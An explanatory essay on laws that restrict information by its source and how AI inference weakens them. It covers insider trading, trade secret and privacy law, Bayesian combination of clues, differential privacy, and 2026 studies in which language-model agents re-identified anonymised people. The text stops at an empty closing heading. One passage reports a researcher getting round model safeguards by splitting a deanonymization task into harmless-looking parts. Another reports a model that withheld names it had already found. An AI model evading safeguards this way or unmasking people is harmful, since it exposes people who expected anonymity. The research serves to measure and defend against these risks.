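# Laws that restrict information by its source, and AI systems that infer it

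## What does it mean to restrict information by its source?

Many laws restrict information based on where it came from. A trader may not buy shares on a tip that a company director leaked for money, and a manufacturer may not copy a recipe that a rival's employee sold in breach of contract. But both are mostly free to work out the same facts themselves. Insider trading law, trade secret law, much of privacy law and part of discrimination law work this way. AI systems make this approach harder to sustain because they can infer facts that people once had to get from a prohibited source.

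A source rule makes information off limits because of where it came from or how somebody obtained it. For example, school pupils may not see an exam paper beforehand, but they may study ten years of old papers and guess what will come up. A pupil who guesses every question correctly has not broken the rule.

A conclusion rule forbids reaching or holding a particular conclusion, however it is reached. Suppose the school marks its scripts anonymously and tells markers not to identify the candidates. A marker who identifies a candidate from their handwriting breaks this rule, as does one who looks at the seating plan.

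A use rule allows a person to know something but forbids acting on it for a given purpose. For example, a teacher may know that one candidate is her neighbour's son, but she may not let that affect his mark.

Lawmakers sometimes combine source rules with use rules. Roberts (2015), in *Protecting privacy to prevent discrimination*, traces how American law came to cover genetic information at work. Early state laws let employers obtain this information and only banned them from discriminating with it, which is a use rule. The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 kept a ban on use and added a source rule that bans employers from acquiring the information. Roberts argues that the ban on acquisition exists to support the ban on use, because Congress put it in the antidiscrimination part of the statute and not in the part on confidentiality.

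### An invented example

Suppose someone gives an AI model a food company's public job adverts and shipping records, along with its staff's public social media posts. The company is advertising for a technician with experience of vacuum chambers, and its finance department has stopped hiring. The shipping records show regular deliveries of liquid nitrogen to a plant that the company says only dries fruit. Two managers have posted photographs from the town where a larger rival has its head office. The posts also show that a named employee has left her running club and started asking colleagues about ginger tea.

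The model uses several hundred details of this kind to draw three conclusions: the company is about to be bought, its secret drying process works in a particular way, and the named employee is pregnant. Suppose all three are correct. The model read only permitted material, meaning information that anyone was free to obtain and use. Nobody hacked a server, paid a bribe or broke a promise. The model reached its conclusions by inference, which means using reasoning or statistics to get from other facts to a fact that nobody disclosed.

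### Three ways to hold the same fact

An investor could learn of that takeover in three ways. She could bribe a secretary for the board minutes. A colleague who had bought the minutes could give her a price forecast based on them without showing them to her. Or she could infer the takeover by running the model. She would believe the same thing each time, but source rules forbid taking the minutes, often cover the derived forecast, and usually allow the inference.

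American trade secret law puts all of this in one list of definitions, the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). The law forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", including theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. It also forbids using or disclosing knowledge "derived from or through" someone who used such means, if the later holder knew or had reason to know. Improper means do not include independent derivation or reverse engineering, which is working out from a finished product how it was made. The common law supports the same conclusion for a model that reads adverts. The ABA's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), a chapter in a handbook for practitioners, quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, as saying that independent "analysis of publicly available products or information" is not improper.

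The classic reason for restricting derived facts as well comes from a criminal case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silverthorne Lumber Co., Inc. v. United States* (1920). Federal officers had detained the company's owners and, without legal authority, taken all the books and papers from its office. A court ordered the government to return the originals, but prosecutors then used what they had learned from them to subpoena the same papers. Justice Holmes wrote that permitting this would reduce the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, "to a form of words". If the restriction covered only the stolen object, a wrongdoer could read it, return it and keep the benefit. The restriction therefore covers the taken information and anything derived from it. But Holmes added that the facts do not become "sacred and inaccessible", and that the government could prove them like any others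 if it learned them from an independent source.

The legal status of a fact therefore depends on who holds it and how that person got it. For example, *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974) involved former employees of Harshaw, a maker of synthetic crystals, who had joined a competitor. The Supreme Court restored a trial judge's order that barred them from using 20 of Harshaw's manufacturing secrets until the secrets became public or the defendants obtained them from someone with a legal right to share them. Any stranger who invented the same methods could use them immediately.

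Under a source rule, it also matters how someone actually got the information, not how someone could have got it. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* advises prosecutors that a rival who bribed an employee for a process cannot defend himself by showing that a good chemist could have worked it out. Holmes took the same position in 1920, although American courts have since made an exception for evidence the police would inevitably have found. A source rule thus depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what people or machines derived from it.

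### Where source enters the law

Insider trading law protects investors against people who exploit material nonpublic information, meaning facts about a security that are not public and that a reasonable investor would consider important. In the United States, whether an outsider may trade on a tip depends on where the tip came from. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983), the outsider must refrain from trading only if the insider breached a duty by giving the tip and the outsider knew or should have known of the breach.

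European Union law is based on the idea that investors should be on an equal footing, which the American court rejected in *Dirks*, but it reaches much the same result. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, explain that a recital to the Market Abuse Regulation, a passage that guides its interpretation, generally exempts research and estimates based on publicly available data. In an example they take from the British regulator's handbook, a train passenger who sees a factory on fire may call her broker and sell shares in the factory's owner.

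Trade secret law protects business information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The law restricts this information by source because it prohibits acquiring the secret by "improper means" but lets anyone who arrives at it honestly use it.

Most privacy statutes aim to give people control over the data that organisations hold about them. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which a company gives notice of what it collects, people agree or opt out, and stricter rules cover sensitive data such as facts about health. The source of a fact matters because notice and consent apply when data is collected, and a fact that the company infers later has not gone through either step.

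Discrimination law protects people from worse treatment because of a trait such as race, sex or disability. It is mainly a use rule, since an employer may know the trait but may not act on it. It also restricts source in some cases, such as genetic information and disability, where lawmakers forbid employers even to ask.

These fields differ considerably in which sources they forbid, and theft is not always one of them. Coffee (2013) describes a thief who breaks into an office, reads the files and trades on what they contain. The thief has breached no duty of loyalty and so presumably escapes American insider trading liability, even if he is punished for the burglary. Coffee calls the scope of the law arbitrary, partly for this reason.

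### Why lawmakers chose source

One reason to restrict information by its source is that a wrongful taking is easier to prove than a motive, because it tends to leave copies, payments and witnesses. Congress addressed a similar problem of proof in disability law, according to the *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) on questions to job applicants from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. Applicants who were turned down could not necessarily tell whether the cause was a disability, a lack of skill or a bad reference. Congress therefore barred employers from asking about disability, or ordering a medical examination, before making a conditional offer. An applicant can testify that an interviewer asked a prohibited question, but can rarely testify to why the interviewer chose someone else.

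The Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way about share tips. In *Dirks*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American markets, objected that insiders could always invent a business reason for talking. The Court replied that judges need not "read the parties' minds" and could look at objective facts, above all whether the insider gained money or reputation by the disclosure. The advantage is only relative, though. The Court conceded in *Dirks* that personal benefit is not always easy to determine, and in *Kewanee* that an owner may hardly be able to discover or prove that a secret leaked by theft or betrayal.

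Source rules also protect two different people's reward for research. The first is the discoverer. Harshaw began its crystal research in 1949 and spent more than $1 million before it grew a 17-inch crystal in 1966. Bicron, which former Harshaw employees formed or joined, opened in August 1969 and had grown one by April 1970. Some of that speed surely came from skill the employees were entitled to take with them, but the lower courts found that they had also used Harshaw's secrets, and so had avoided much of the time and money that Harshaw spent.

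The other person is the outsider who works out the information independently. The Court in *Dirks* worried that a duty based only on receiving inside information would inhibit market analysts, whose job is to "ferret out and analyze information" and whose findings make share prices more accurate. Ayres and Choi (2001), in *Internalizing Outsider Trading*, describe the resulting attitude to most investors as laissez-faire, meaning that they may seek an informational edge and trade on it.

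When legislators go further than restricting information by its source, they ask for something in return, as patent law shows. A patent is a use rule that binds everybody, so its holder can stop even an independent inventor from using the invention. In exchange, the holder must publish the method, and the right expires, after 17 years at the time of *Kewanee*. The owner of a trade secret publishes nothing and has no fixed expiry date, but gets much weaker protection, which the Court compared to a sieve beside patent law's barrier.

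A conclusion rule would also restrict liberty, because it would make people answerable for what they had worked out in their own heads, sometimes without meaning to. Even Justice Blackmun, who dissented in *Dirks* and wanted a broader ban on insider trading, had accepted in an earlier case that traders need not disclose facts they obtained honestly and by "diligence or acumen". Bambauer (2014) argues in *Is Data Speech?* that the First Amendment protects a right to create knowledge and that data privacy laws "regulate minds, not technology".

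Taken that far, the argument would also undermine source rules. Bambauer objects to many limits on data collection on the ground that lawmakers impose them precisely because data may inform people and give them new opinions. The liberty argument is also most persuasive for a person thinking at a desk, and a company running software over millions of customer records has a less obvious claim to be left alone.

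### The assumption that inference is hard

All of these reasons depend on the assumption that working out a secret is slow, expensive and rare. While that is true, having a well-kept secret is some evidence that somebody took it. If a newcomer matches 17 years of research in eight months, people will ask how. Independent discoverers earn their reward because they also did the work. And society can leave thinking unregulated because few people will work out any particular secret.

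Lawmakers and judges understood that secrets could be inferred. In *Kewanee*, the Court cited studies of simultaneous discovery in science to conclude that if an invention were kept hidden, others would probably soon develop it independently. It counted this in favour of trade secret law, since an owner who could not keep an idea from others for ever posed little threat to the patent system. The arrangement depended on secrets getting out slowly enough to give the discoverer a head start, but soon enough to spare the public a permanent monopoly.

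Under the U.S. Code, information qualifies as a trade secret only if others cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. If a model can easily infer the food company's drying process from its adverts and delivery records, the company may have trouble showing that the process is still a trade secret, even in a case against someone who stole it.

Poelzig and Dittrich acknowledge that processing large volumes of satellite images, social media posts and similar data was still so expensive in 2025 that few institutional investors could do it. They treat this cost as irrelevant under EU insider trading law, because the exemption depends on whether the public could lawfully obtain the data, not on who can afford to analyse it. On their reading, the rule would therefore stay the same if inference became cheap.

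Solove is much more pessimistic about privacy law. His early example is Target, the American retailer, which by 2012 was using an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. He says AI systems draw such inferences more readily and far more precisely than people can, and find patterns that no person would notice. Shoppers who agreed to share a list of purchases had in effect disclosed a medical fact. The two assessments differ because the fields have different aims. Securities regulators want prices to reflect facts, so they want to encourage outsiders to make inferences about takeovers. It is hard to name a comparable public benefit when a shop infers a pregnancy.

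## How can a withheld fact be inferred, and how well do current systems do it?

Most inferences about withheld facts combine weak clues. Target, for example, inferred pregnancy from purchases of products that other people also buy. Buying only unscented lotion or only cotton balls is weak evidence of pregnancy, but a shopper who starts buying several such products at once is much more likely to be pregnant than one who buys none of them. The arithmetic for combining these clues is simple enough to do by hand.

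### How weak clues add up

The food company's employee has left her running club and started asking about ginger tea. Suppose she has also stopped drinking wine at office parties. The strength of each clue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the clue is among people who have a trait as among people who lack it. If 40% of pregnant employees drop out of a sports club and 10% of other employees do, the ratio is 4. Suppose the ratio is 5 for asking about the tea (50% against 10%) and 6 for giving up wine (60% against 10%).

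The calculation also needs a base rate, which is the share of people in the group who have the trait. If 5% of employees are pregnant, the odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each clue multiplies the first number by its ratio. The running club brings the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. The tea brings them to 20 to 19, or 51%, and the wine to 120 to 19, or about 86%. The wine, the strongest clue, would have given only 24% alone.

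The same three clues are much less useful when the trait is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, they raise the odds from 1:999 to 120:999, a probability of only about 11%. In a group of 100,000 people, 100 would have the trait and 99,900 would not, so most of the people who fit all three clues would not have it.

| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 5,000 | 100 |
| Of these, people who show all three clues | 600 | 12 |
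| People without the trait | 95,000 | 99,900 |
| Of these, people who show all three clues | 95 | about 100 |
| Chance that a person with all three clues has the trait | 86% | 11% |

The clues are equally good in both columns, but when hardly anyone has the trait, most matches are coincidences.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that within each group a person who shows one clue is no more or less likely to show another. Real clues often overlap. People with upset stomachs may drink ginger tea and avoid wine whether or not they are pregnant. If every tea drinker also avoided wine, the second clue would add nothing and the probability would stay at 51%. In a milder case, 30% of the tea drinkers who are not pregnant avoid wine, instead of 10%, while the figure for pregnant tea drinkers stays at 60%. The ratio for avoiding wine then falls from 6 to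 2, and the odds of pregnancy are 40 to 19, or 68%. Multiplying the original ratios would still give 86%. The ratio for each new clue should therefore be measured among people who already show the earlier clues. Occasionally this ratio is higher than the original one, because the two clues rarely occur together in people who lack the trait.

Clues can also count against a conclusion. If the employee books a diving holiday, and pregnant employees do that a tenth as often as others, the odds of pregnancy drop from 120:19 to 12:19, a probability of 39%.

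Identity is an extreme case of a rare trait, because only one person has it. Suppose someone wants to know which of 89,000 accounts on a website belongs to a particular woman. The odds for any one account start at 1 to 88,999. Five independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise the probability to 53%, and a sixth would raise it to 92%. People give away six such clues quite easily, for example by mentioning a city, an employer and a hobby. ZIP code, birth date and sex alone single out between 63% and 87% of Americans, according to estimates that Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*.

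### Why no useful release of data can prevent it

A statistics office that publishes useful data cannot prevent every such inference, however carefully it chooses what to publish. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet this standard against every reader, because some readers already know facts that they can combine with the database to learn more about an individual.

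Her example was the height of the radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and someone knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can use the database to work out Gross's exact height, whether or not her own height is in it. Someone with the same outside knowledge but no database learns very little.

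The proof extends this to any release that teaches its readers something they could not have guessed. In the construction, someone turns the answers that the release will provide into a random-looking string, uses that string as a key to encrypt a secret about a person, and gives the encrypted secret to an outsider. The outsider cannot read it until the data come out, but can then rebuild the key and decrypt it. Adding noise to the published figures does not prevent this, because a version of the construction tolerates errors as long as the figures stay roughly right. Under the theorem, an outsider who sees the release is almost certain to learn the secret, while one who has only the encrypted message has almost no chance.

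People are unlikely to hand out encrypted secrets of this kind. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that the proof shows only that one "arguably contrived" adversary exists, and they do not want researchers to give up on limiting disclosure. They conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Inferential or Differential*, object that the proof's practical meaning is unclear because it models the adversary as a computer, and a human may behave differently.

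In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) imagine a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes can now infer that he has a higher risk of cancer, and may raise his premium, even if he never took part in the study. The insurer needs only the likelihood ratio from the study and the fact that the man smokes. Controlling the data could prevent this inference only by suppressing the finding that the study was done to produce.

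### Differential privacy as a source rule

Since Dalenius's standard was out of reach, Dwork proposed a weaker one. Differential privacy limits how much difference any one person's record can make to what a database reveals. Suppose that M is the procedure that produces the published results, and that D and D′ are two databases that are identical except for one person's record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

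Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. At an ε of 0.1, adding or removing a person's record can make any result at most about a tenth more likely. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but less accurate results.

Data holders usually do this by adding random noise. In an example from Dwork and Roth of what the noise prevents, an analyst asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. If the exact answers are 412 and 411, Mr X has the trait. If the software shifts each answer at random by a few units, the difference reveals little about him, but the analyst still knows that about 410 people have the trait.

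Dwork (2011) describes a smoker called Mary, who is harmed by a study's finding and "not by her participation in the data set". She gets no protection from that harm, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without her.

Differential privacy is therefore a source rule in mathematical form. It restricts a fact about a person when the fact comes from her own record, but lets anyone infer the same fact from a general pattern. Like the rule in *Silverthorne*, it also covers derived information, because no later calculation on the published results can extract more about her record than the guarantee allows. The noise in the published figures provides this protection without anyone having to catch violators, whereas a legal rule depends on catching them.

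Differential privacy has the same gap as a legal source rule. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes how a company could learn, with full differential privacy, which "Likes" on a social network go with which sensitive traits, and then infer those traits for every user whose Likes are public. Similarly, a retailer could train a pregnancy predictor that protects every shopper in the training data, and then use it on new customers.

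### Does a statistical inference violate privacy?

The 2020 American census prompted public debate about this gap. In April 2021 the Census Bureau released test data from a differentially private system it planned to use for that census. Kenny and colleagues used the data to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions were as accurate as those based on the 2010 census, which had weaker protection, and they concluded that the new system might not protect everybody's privacy.

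Ten specialists, including Dwork, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) that the result showed the system working as intended. They argue that the predictor captures a relationship between names, places and ethnicity and is not about any individual voter. If a voter moves across the country, the prediction may change even though her ethnicity is the same. They compare this to using research done before a 40-year-old smoker was born to infer that he has a raised cancer risk, and write that calling such an inference a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

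*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) distinguishes statistical inference from a privacy breach, using the example of a census respondent called Jessie. An inference about her is statistical if it rests on the make-up of her community, but it is a breach if it uses her own census record to work out how she differs from that community.

Wang and colleagues argue that privacy models should cover the risk that someone will infer a sensitive fact about one person from other people's records, and point out that differential privacy does not cover it. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) demonstrates this risk by inferring private facts about individuals from differentially private data with some accuracy. Withholding or falsifying their own data did not protect these individuals.

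Philosophers disagree along similar lines. Suppose you publish a photograph of yourself at school, and a stranger works out from it how happy you were and which crowd you belonged to. On one view, you gave up any claim to privacy in those facts by publishing the picture, even if you didn't mean to reveal them. *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2019) argues that a sound account of privacy must allow that inferring facts from information a person has made public can sometimes violate her rights.

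Part of the disagreement is about whether the act in question is publishing the finding that smoking causes cancer or looking up whether a named customer smokes in order to raise his premium. The need to protect science is a very strong argument for allowing the first, because a ban on learning general patterns would end most medical research, but a much weaker one for allowing the second, since the insurer is not doing science. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) accepts that a complete ban on inference would stop most scientific knowledge from being produced, but suggests that policymakers with wider concerns could add policies on how people use data.

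The claim that a prediction concerns only a group also weakens as clues accumulate. A guess based on a surname and a neighbourhood applies to everyone with that name who lives there. But if a system uses hundreds of details that a woman wrote about herself, she may be the only person who fits them all, and a conclusion about the group is then a conclusion about her. Differential privacy is little help here, because she published the details herself rather than having them released through a database.

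### Identifying people from what they write

Older methods for identifying anonymous people needed structured data. Narayanan and Shmatikov, for example, matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named profiles on a public film website using a handful of films. Large language models can work from ordinary writing. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that these models could infer from people's online posts where they lived, what work they did and how much they earned. By 2026 researchers were also asking whether models could name the writer.

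The first of these tests used real people who had reason to expect anonymity. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 125 interviews with scientists and used a language model to pick out 24 that mentioned published work. Another model then searched the web for publications that matched each description and gave each candidate a confidence rating. Li checked the seven matches with the highest rating by hand and accepted six, some of which were dissertations and so identified a single author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

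Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

A month later, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the same interviews without splitting up the task. They judged that their system named nine people correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no answer for the other 22. These totals are uncertain because neither team had the true names and both judged each match themselves.

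To get firmer results, Lermen and colleagues tested 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they already knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, links and usernames from a summary of each user's posts, and an AI agent with web search then tried to identify the user. It identified 226 correctly, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. The cost was $1 to $4 per person.

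A larger test began with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The procedure had four steps:

1. A language model summarised what each account's posts revealed about its owner.
2. Software turned the summaries into lists of numbers, placed similar ones close together, and retrieved the 100 accounts nearest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. One model chose the likeliest of the 100 or declined to choose, and a stronger model checked the choice.
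4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the researchers discarded matches below a threshold.

The procedure found 45.1% of the people when the threshold was set so that 99% of the accepted matches were right. An older method adapted from the Netflix attack found 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from the third step, since similarity search without it found 4.4%.

People who had written more were much easier to match, as expected when many weak clues are combined. In another test, the researchers split each person's posts into two halves for 9,781 film fans on the discussion site Reddit, then tried to match the halves using only the films each person had reviewed. When they required 90% of matches to be right, they matched 3.1% of the users whose halves had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose halves had ten or more in common.

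Several features of the study probably inflate the results, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. People who link their forum account to their professional profile are not trying hard to hide their identity, and they may mention their job or city more freely than people who are. Two halves of one account are also more alike than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate. Some of the Hacker News and Reddit posts may also have been in the models' training data.

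How often the attack's answers are correct depends on how many targets have a match in the pool. In most of the tests every target had one, which would rarely be true for a real attacker. Lermen and colleagues therefore estimated that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the attack would still find about 9% of those who did, with 90% of its answers correct. But they had only 5,000 targets without a match on which to measure false alarms, and the estimate works only if the system raised none at the threshold used. A true false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 could easily produce none in a sample of 5,000. With a million targets, of whom 100 had a match, the attack would then give about nine correct names and 100 wrong ones. The study shows that the attack works when the person is in the pool, but it does not establish how reliable the answers are when she probably is not.

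### What happens when people try to hide

To measure defences, Wen and Li (*AGENTDOXX*, 2026) built a test with known answers. For each of 822 people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, they collected facts from web pages the person had linked to and had a language model write an invented interview with that person. They removed direct identifiers such as names. Thirty human judges who saw a mixture of invented and real Anthropic interviews could not tell which were which.

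The researchers then tested 15 configurations of language models. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews, and two of these used models that anyone could download. A provider that monitors its own service cannot stop people from using a downloaded model.

The models' confidence ratings also helped separate correct names from wrong ones. Across the six strongest configurations with web search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high confidence. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking them.

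Three of the downloadable models named between 15% and 28% of the people without web search. They relied on what they had learned in training, so some of the correct answers may have come more from memory than from reasoning at the time. This makes it harder to call such an answer an inference, because the source of what a model learned in training is often unknown.

To compare defences, Wen and Li took 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved and ran 12 configurations on them.

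| Defence | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Masking named people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Masking them and paraphrasing the text | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that earlier attacks had relied on | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Ordinary masking did little to hide people's identities because most of the clues were in phrases without names, such as a job description next to a project and a date. After masking, at least one model could still identify 85.3% of the people. False details worked better, but some of the models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcript errors and still named the right person.

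The instruction to protect privacy was the most effective at reducing the number of people named, but the models could still find out who they were. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. One configuration, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, never named anyone under this instruction, so checking only its answers would have suggested that the defence was perfect. Yet it had retrieved the right name for 62% of the interviews.

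Oh and colleagues found a similar problem with masking. They built a benchmark of 675 European human rights judgments and invented online posts, which together mention 1,712 people. Even when software masked more than 90% of the passages containing personal details, it protected as few as 33% of those details from a model that reasoned from the remaining text. Methods that focused on the main person in a document left the other people in it more exposed.

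These figures don't measure the risk to an ordinary person. The people in AgentDoxx had all chosen to describe themselves in public, and most had plenty of searchable material online. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews and verified matches for only 43, or 3.4%. An earlier test by Nyffenegger and colleagues, cited by Lermen and colleagues, found that even the best models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

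But the models are improving quickly. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, used web search to identify 42.0% of the people in the 143 interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting.

Lermen and colleagues think the models make inference faster and cheaper, since an agent can do in minutes what might take a person hours. They do not think the models find anything a skilled investigator would miss. Source rules rely on inference being slow and expensive, which is becoming less true, at least for inferring identity.

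### Can AI infer everything from everything?

Some privacy scholars have concluded that AI can infer any fact about a person from almost any data, and that the law should therefore stop treating some categories of data as more sensitive than others. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) call this privacy nihilism and argue that it accepts AI developers' claims uncritically. They argue that many models that appear to discover a hidden trait have only found a pattern in data that has no meaningful connection to that trait, a mistake they call conceptual overfitting.

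One of their examples is a 2017 study by Reece and Danforth that claimed to find signs of depression in the colours of people's Instagram photographs. Online workers filled in a standard questionnaire, the researchers sorted them into depressed and healthy groups by their answers, and a model learned which colours went with which group. A doctor would use a questionnaire alongside an interview, medical history and physical examination. The model predicted only questionnaire scores, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum say is not the same as diagnosing depression.

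They find the same weakness in other models. Developers who need photographs labeled by race often pay workers to label them, and settle disagreements by majority vote. The model then learns how the majority saw each face. Other systems base one inference on another. One study inferred how people were moving from the motion sensors in their phones, then inferred their emotions from how they were moving. Errors build up this way. If each of two steps is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right only 64% of the time.

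High accuracy scores do not resolve this objection, because they measure agreement with labels that may be poor. They can also seem more impressive than they are. Engelmann and Nissenbaum mention a model that predicted from people's faces whether they were Democrats or Republicans, with 72% accuracy. Suppose another model correctly classified 72% of people with an illness and 72% of people without it. A positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 72 to 28, or about 2.6. If 5% of people had the illness, a positive result would raise the probability that a person had it from 5% to only 12%.

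This criticism is convincing for many of the models it addresses, but it does not apply to the identification experiments of 2026. Whether a Hacker News account belongs to a particular person is a matter of fact, and Lermen and colleagues could check it. The clues were also plainly relevant. When a scientist describes her project in an interview and a paper describes the same project, one is clearly evidence about the other, even without a theory to explain why.

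An inference can be checked only if something independent of the model could prove it wrong. Identity, home town and employer can be checked this way. So can a pregnancy, or a takeover of the kind that investors try to predict from public data, because later events will settle the question. Character, trustworthiness and "employability" cannot, since the model's output can only be compared with somebody's opinion of the person. Depression and political outlook are in between. Party registration, for example, is a matter of record, but a person's politics may be more complicated than their registration shows.

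Some scholars argue that restricting sensitive data at its source is no longer enough, and for facts that can be checked, their case is strong. Engelmann and Nissenbaum, who criticise these scholars, still accept that AI inferences "shake any privacy regulation" that relies on restricting categories of data. They would keep the categories but also ask who is sharing the information and for what purpose, an approach Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity.

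Inferences about contested traits can cause harm even when the science behind them is weak. Many American insurers use credit scores to set premiums, on the theory that people who manage money well also drive carefully and look after their homes. An insurer can profit from such a correlation without knowing whether the theory is true. An employer may likewise reject an applicant because a model rated her unreliable. She cannot take a test to prove that she is reliable, as she could if the model had wrongly inferred that she was pregnant.

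## Is it insider trading to work out a company's secret?

Working out a company's secret is usually not insider trading. An American investor who infers from job adverts and shipping records that a rival is about to buy a food company may buy the food company's shares before the announcement. A European investor may generally do the same, though for different legal reasons. Cases are harder when someone mixes permitted material with information from an insider, which an AI system that reads thousands of documents can do without anyone noticing.

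### Why American law asks about duty

American insider trading law grew out of a general ban on securities fraud. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (July 2026), by Michael, Griswold and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, lists the elements of the offence: a person must buy or sell securities, on the basis of material nonpublic information (MNPI), in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, and with a guilty state of mind such as an intent to deceive. A shareholder who hears good inside news and keeps her shares has generally committed no offence, because she has not traded.

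The investor with the model meets several of these elements. She bought shares because of the takeover, which was important and not public. But she breached no duty, because the Supreme Court has accepted two theories of who owes one and neither covers her.

Under the classical theory, company insiders owe a duty to the shareholders they trade with. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York financial printer, where he handled announcements of five takeover bids. The documents hid the companies' names, but he deduced the targets from the rest of the text and bought their shares. The Court reversed his conviction because he was not an insider of the target companies, had received no confidential information from them and had no relationship with the people who sold him the shares. Merely possessing nonpublic information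 did not oblige him to disclose it.

Chiarella had made an inference, but from confidential documents that belonged to his employer's customers. The Supreme Court did not decide whether he had wronged those customers, because nobody had put that theory to the jury. It answered the question in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm that Grand Metropolitan had hired for a possible bid for Pillsbury. He did no work on the bid, but he bought Pillsbury shares and call options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price.

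O'Hagan owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he could still be guilty under the misappropriation theory, because a person who secretly trades on information entrusted to him deceives its source. A printer who repeated Chiarella's trades today would probably be liable under the same theory. Having to deduce the companies' names would not protect him, since he would have deduced them from documents he was supposed to keep confidential.

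The investor with the model received no leak, so the rule on tips in *Dirks* does not apply to her. She also owes the shareholders no duty and has deceived no source, so she commits no offence.

A stricter SEC rule applies to tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. In *O'Hagan*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this rule even though it requires no breach of duty. But the rule still restricts information by its source. It covers only information that the trader knows or should know came from the bidder, the target or people working for them, so an outsider who infers a tender offer from public data can trade.

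### The mosaic theory

Professional analysts usually supplement public data by visiting factories, interviewing managers and buying data from specialist suppliers. The mosaic theory lets them combine public information with nonpublic details that are not material, even when the resulting conclusion is material and nobody else has reached it.

Suppose the food company's finance director mentions to an analyst that the fruit-drying plant now runs on Saturdays. A reasonable investor would not care much about this. But the analyst combines it with what she knows about the nitrogen deliveries and the advert for a vacuum technician, and concludes that the company is about to launch a major product. She is allowed to trade on that conclusion.

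The theory fails if any single piece of information is both material and nonpublic. If the finance director tells the analyst that a bid is coming next week, no amount of public research can make her trade safe. Michael and colleagues add that a confidentiality agreement or a data supplier's licence, for example, may restrict how a piece is used.

An outsider who uses only public data breaches no duty, whatever she concludes, so she does not need the mosaic theory. The theory mainly protects people who talk to companies and might otherwise be accused of trading on tips.

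AI systems make the theory more useful, since they can find patterns in card spending, app use and satellite images that no analyst would see. They also make it riskier to rely on. Suppose each data set a fund buys has an independent 1% chance of containing MNPI that somebody supplied in breach of a duty. An analyst who uses ten data sets has about a 10% chance of including at least one bad one, while a system that uses 300 has about a 95% chance.

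Materiality may also become harder to judge. Information is material if it matters to the "total mix" available to investors, and Michael and colleagues note that reasonable people can disagree about whether it does. A model might extract great value from a detail that no human investor would notice. That detail is probably immaterial today because the test is based on a reasonable investor, but this could change if most investors start using models that look for such details.

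### Must the trader use the inside information?

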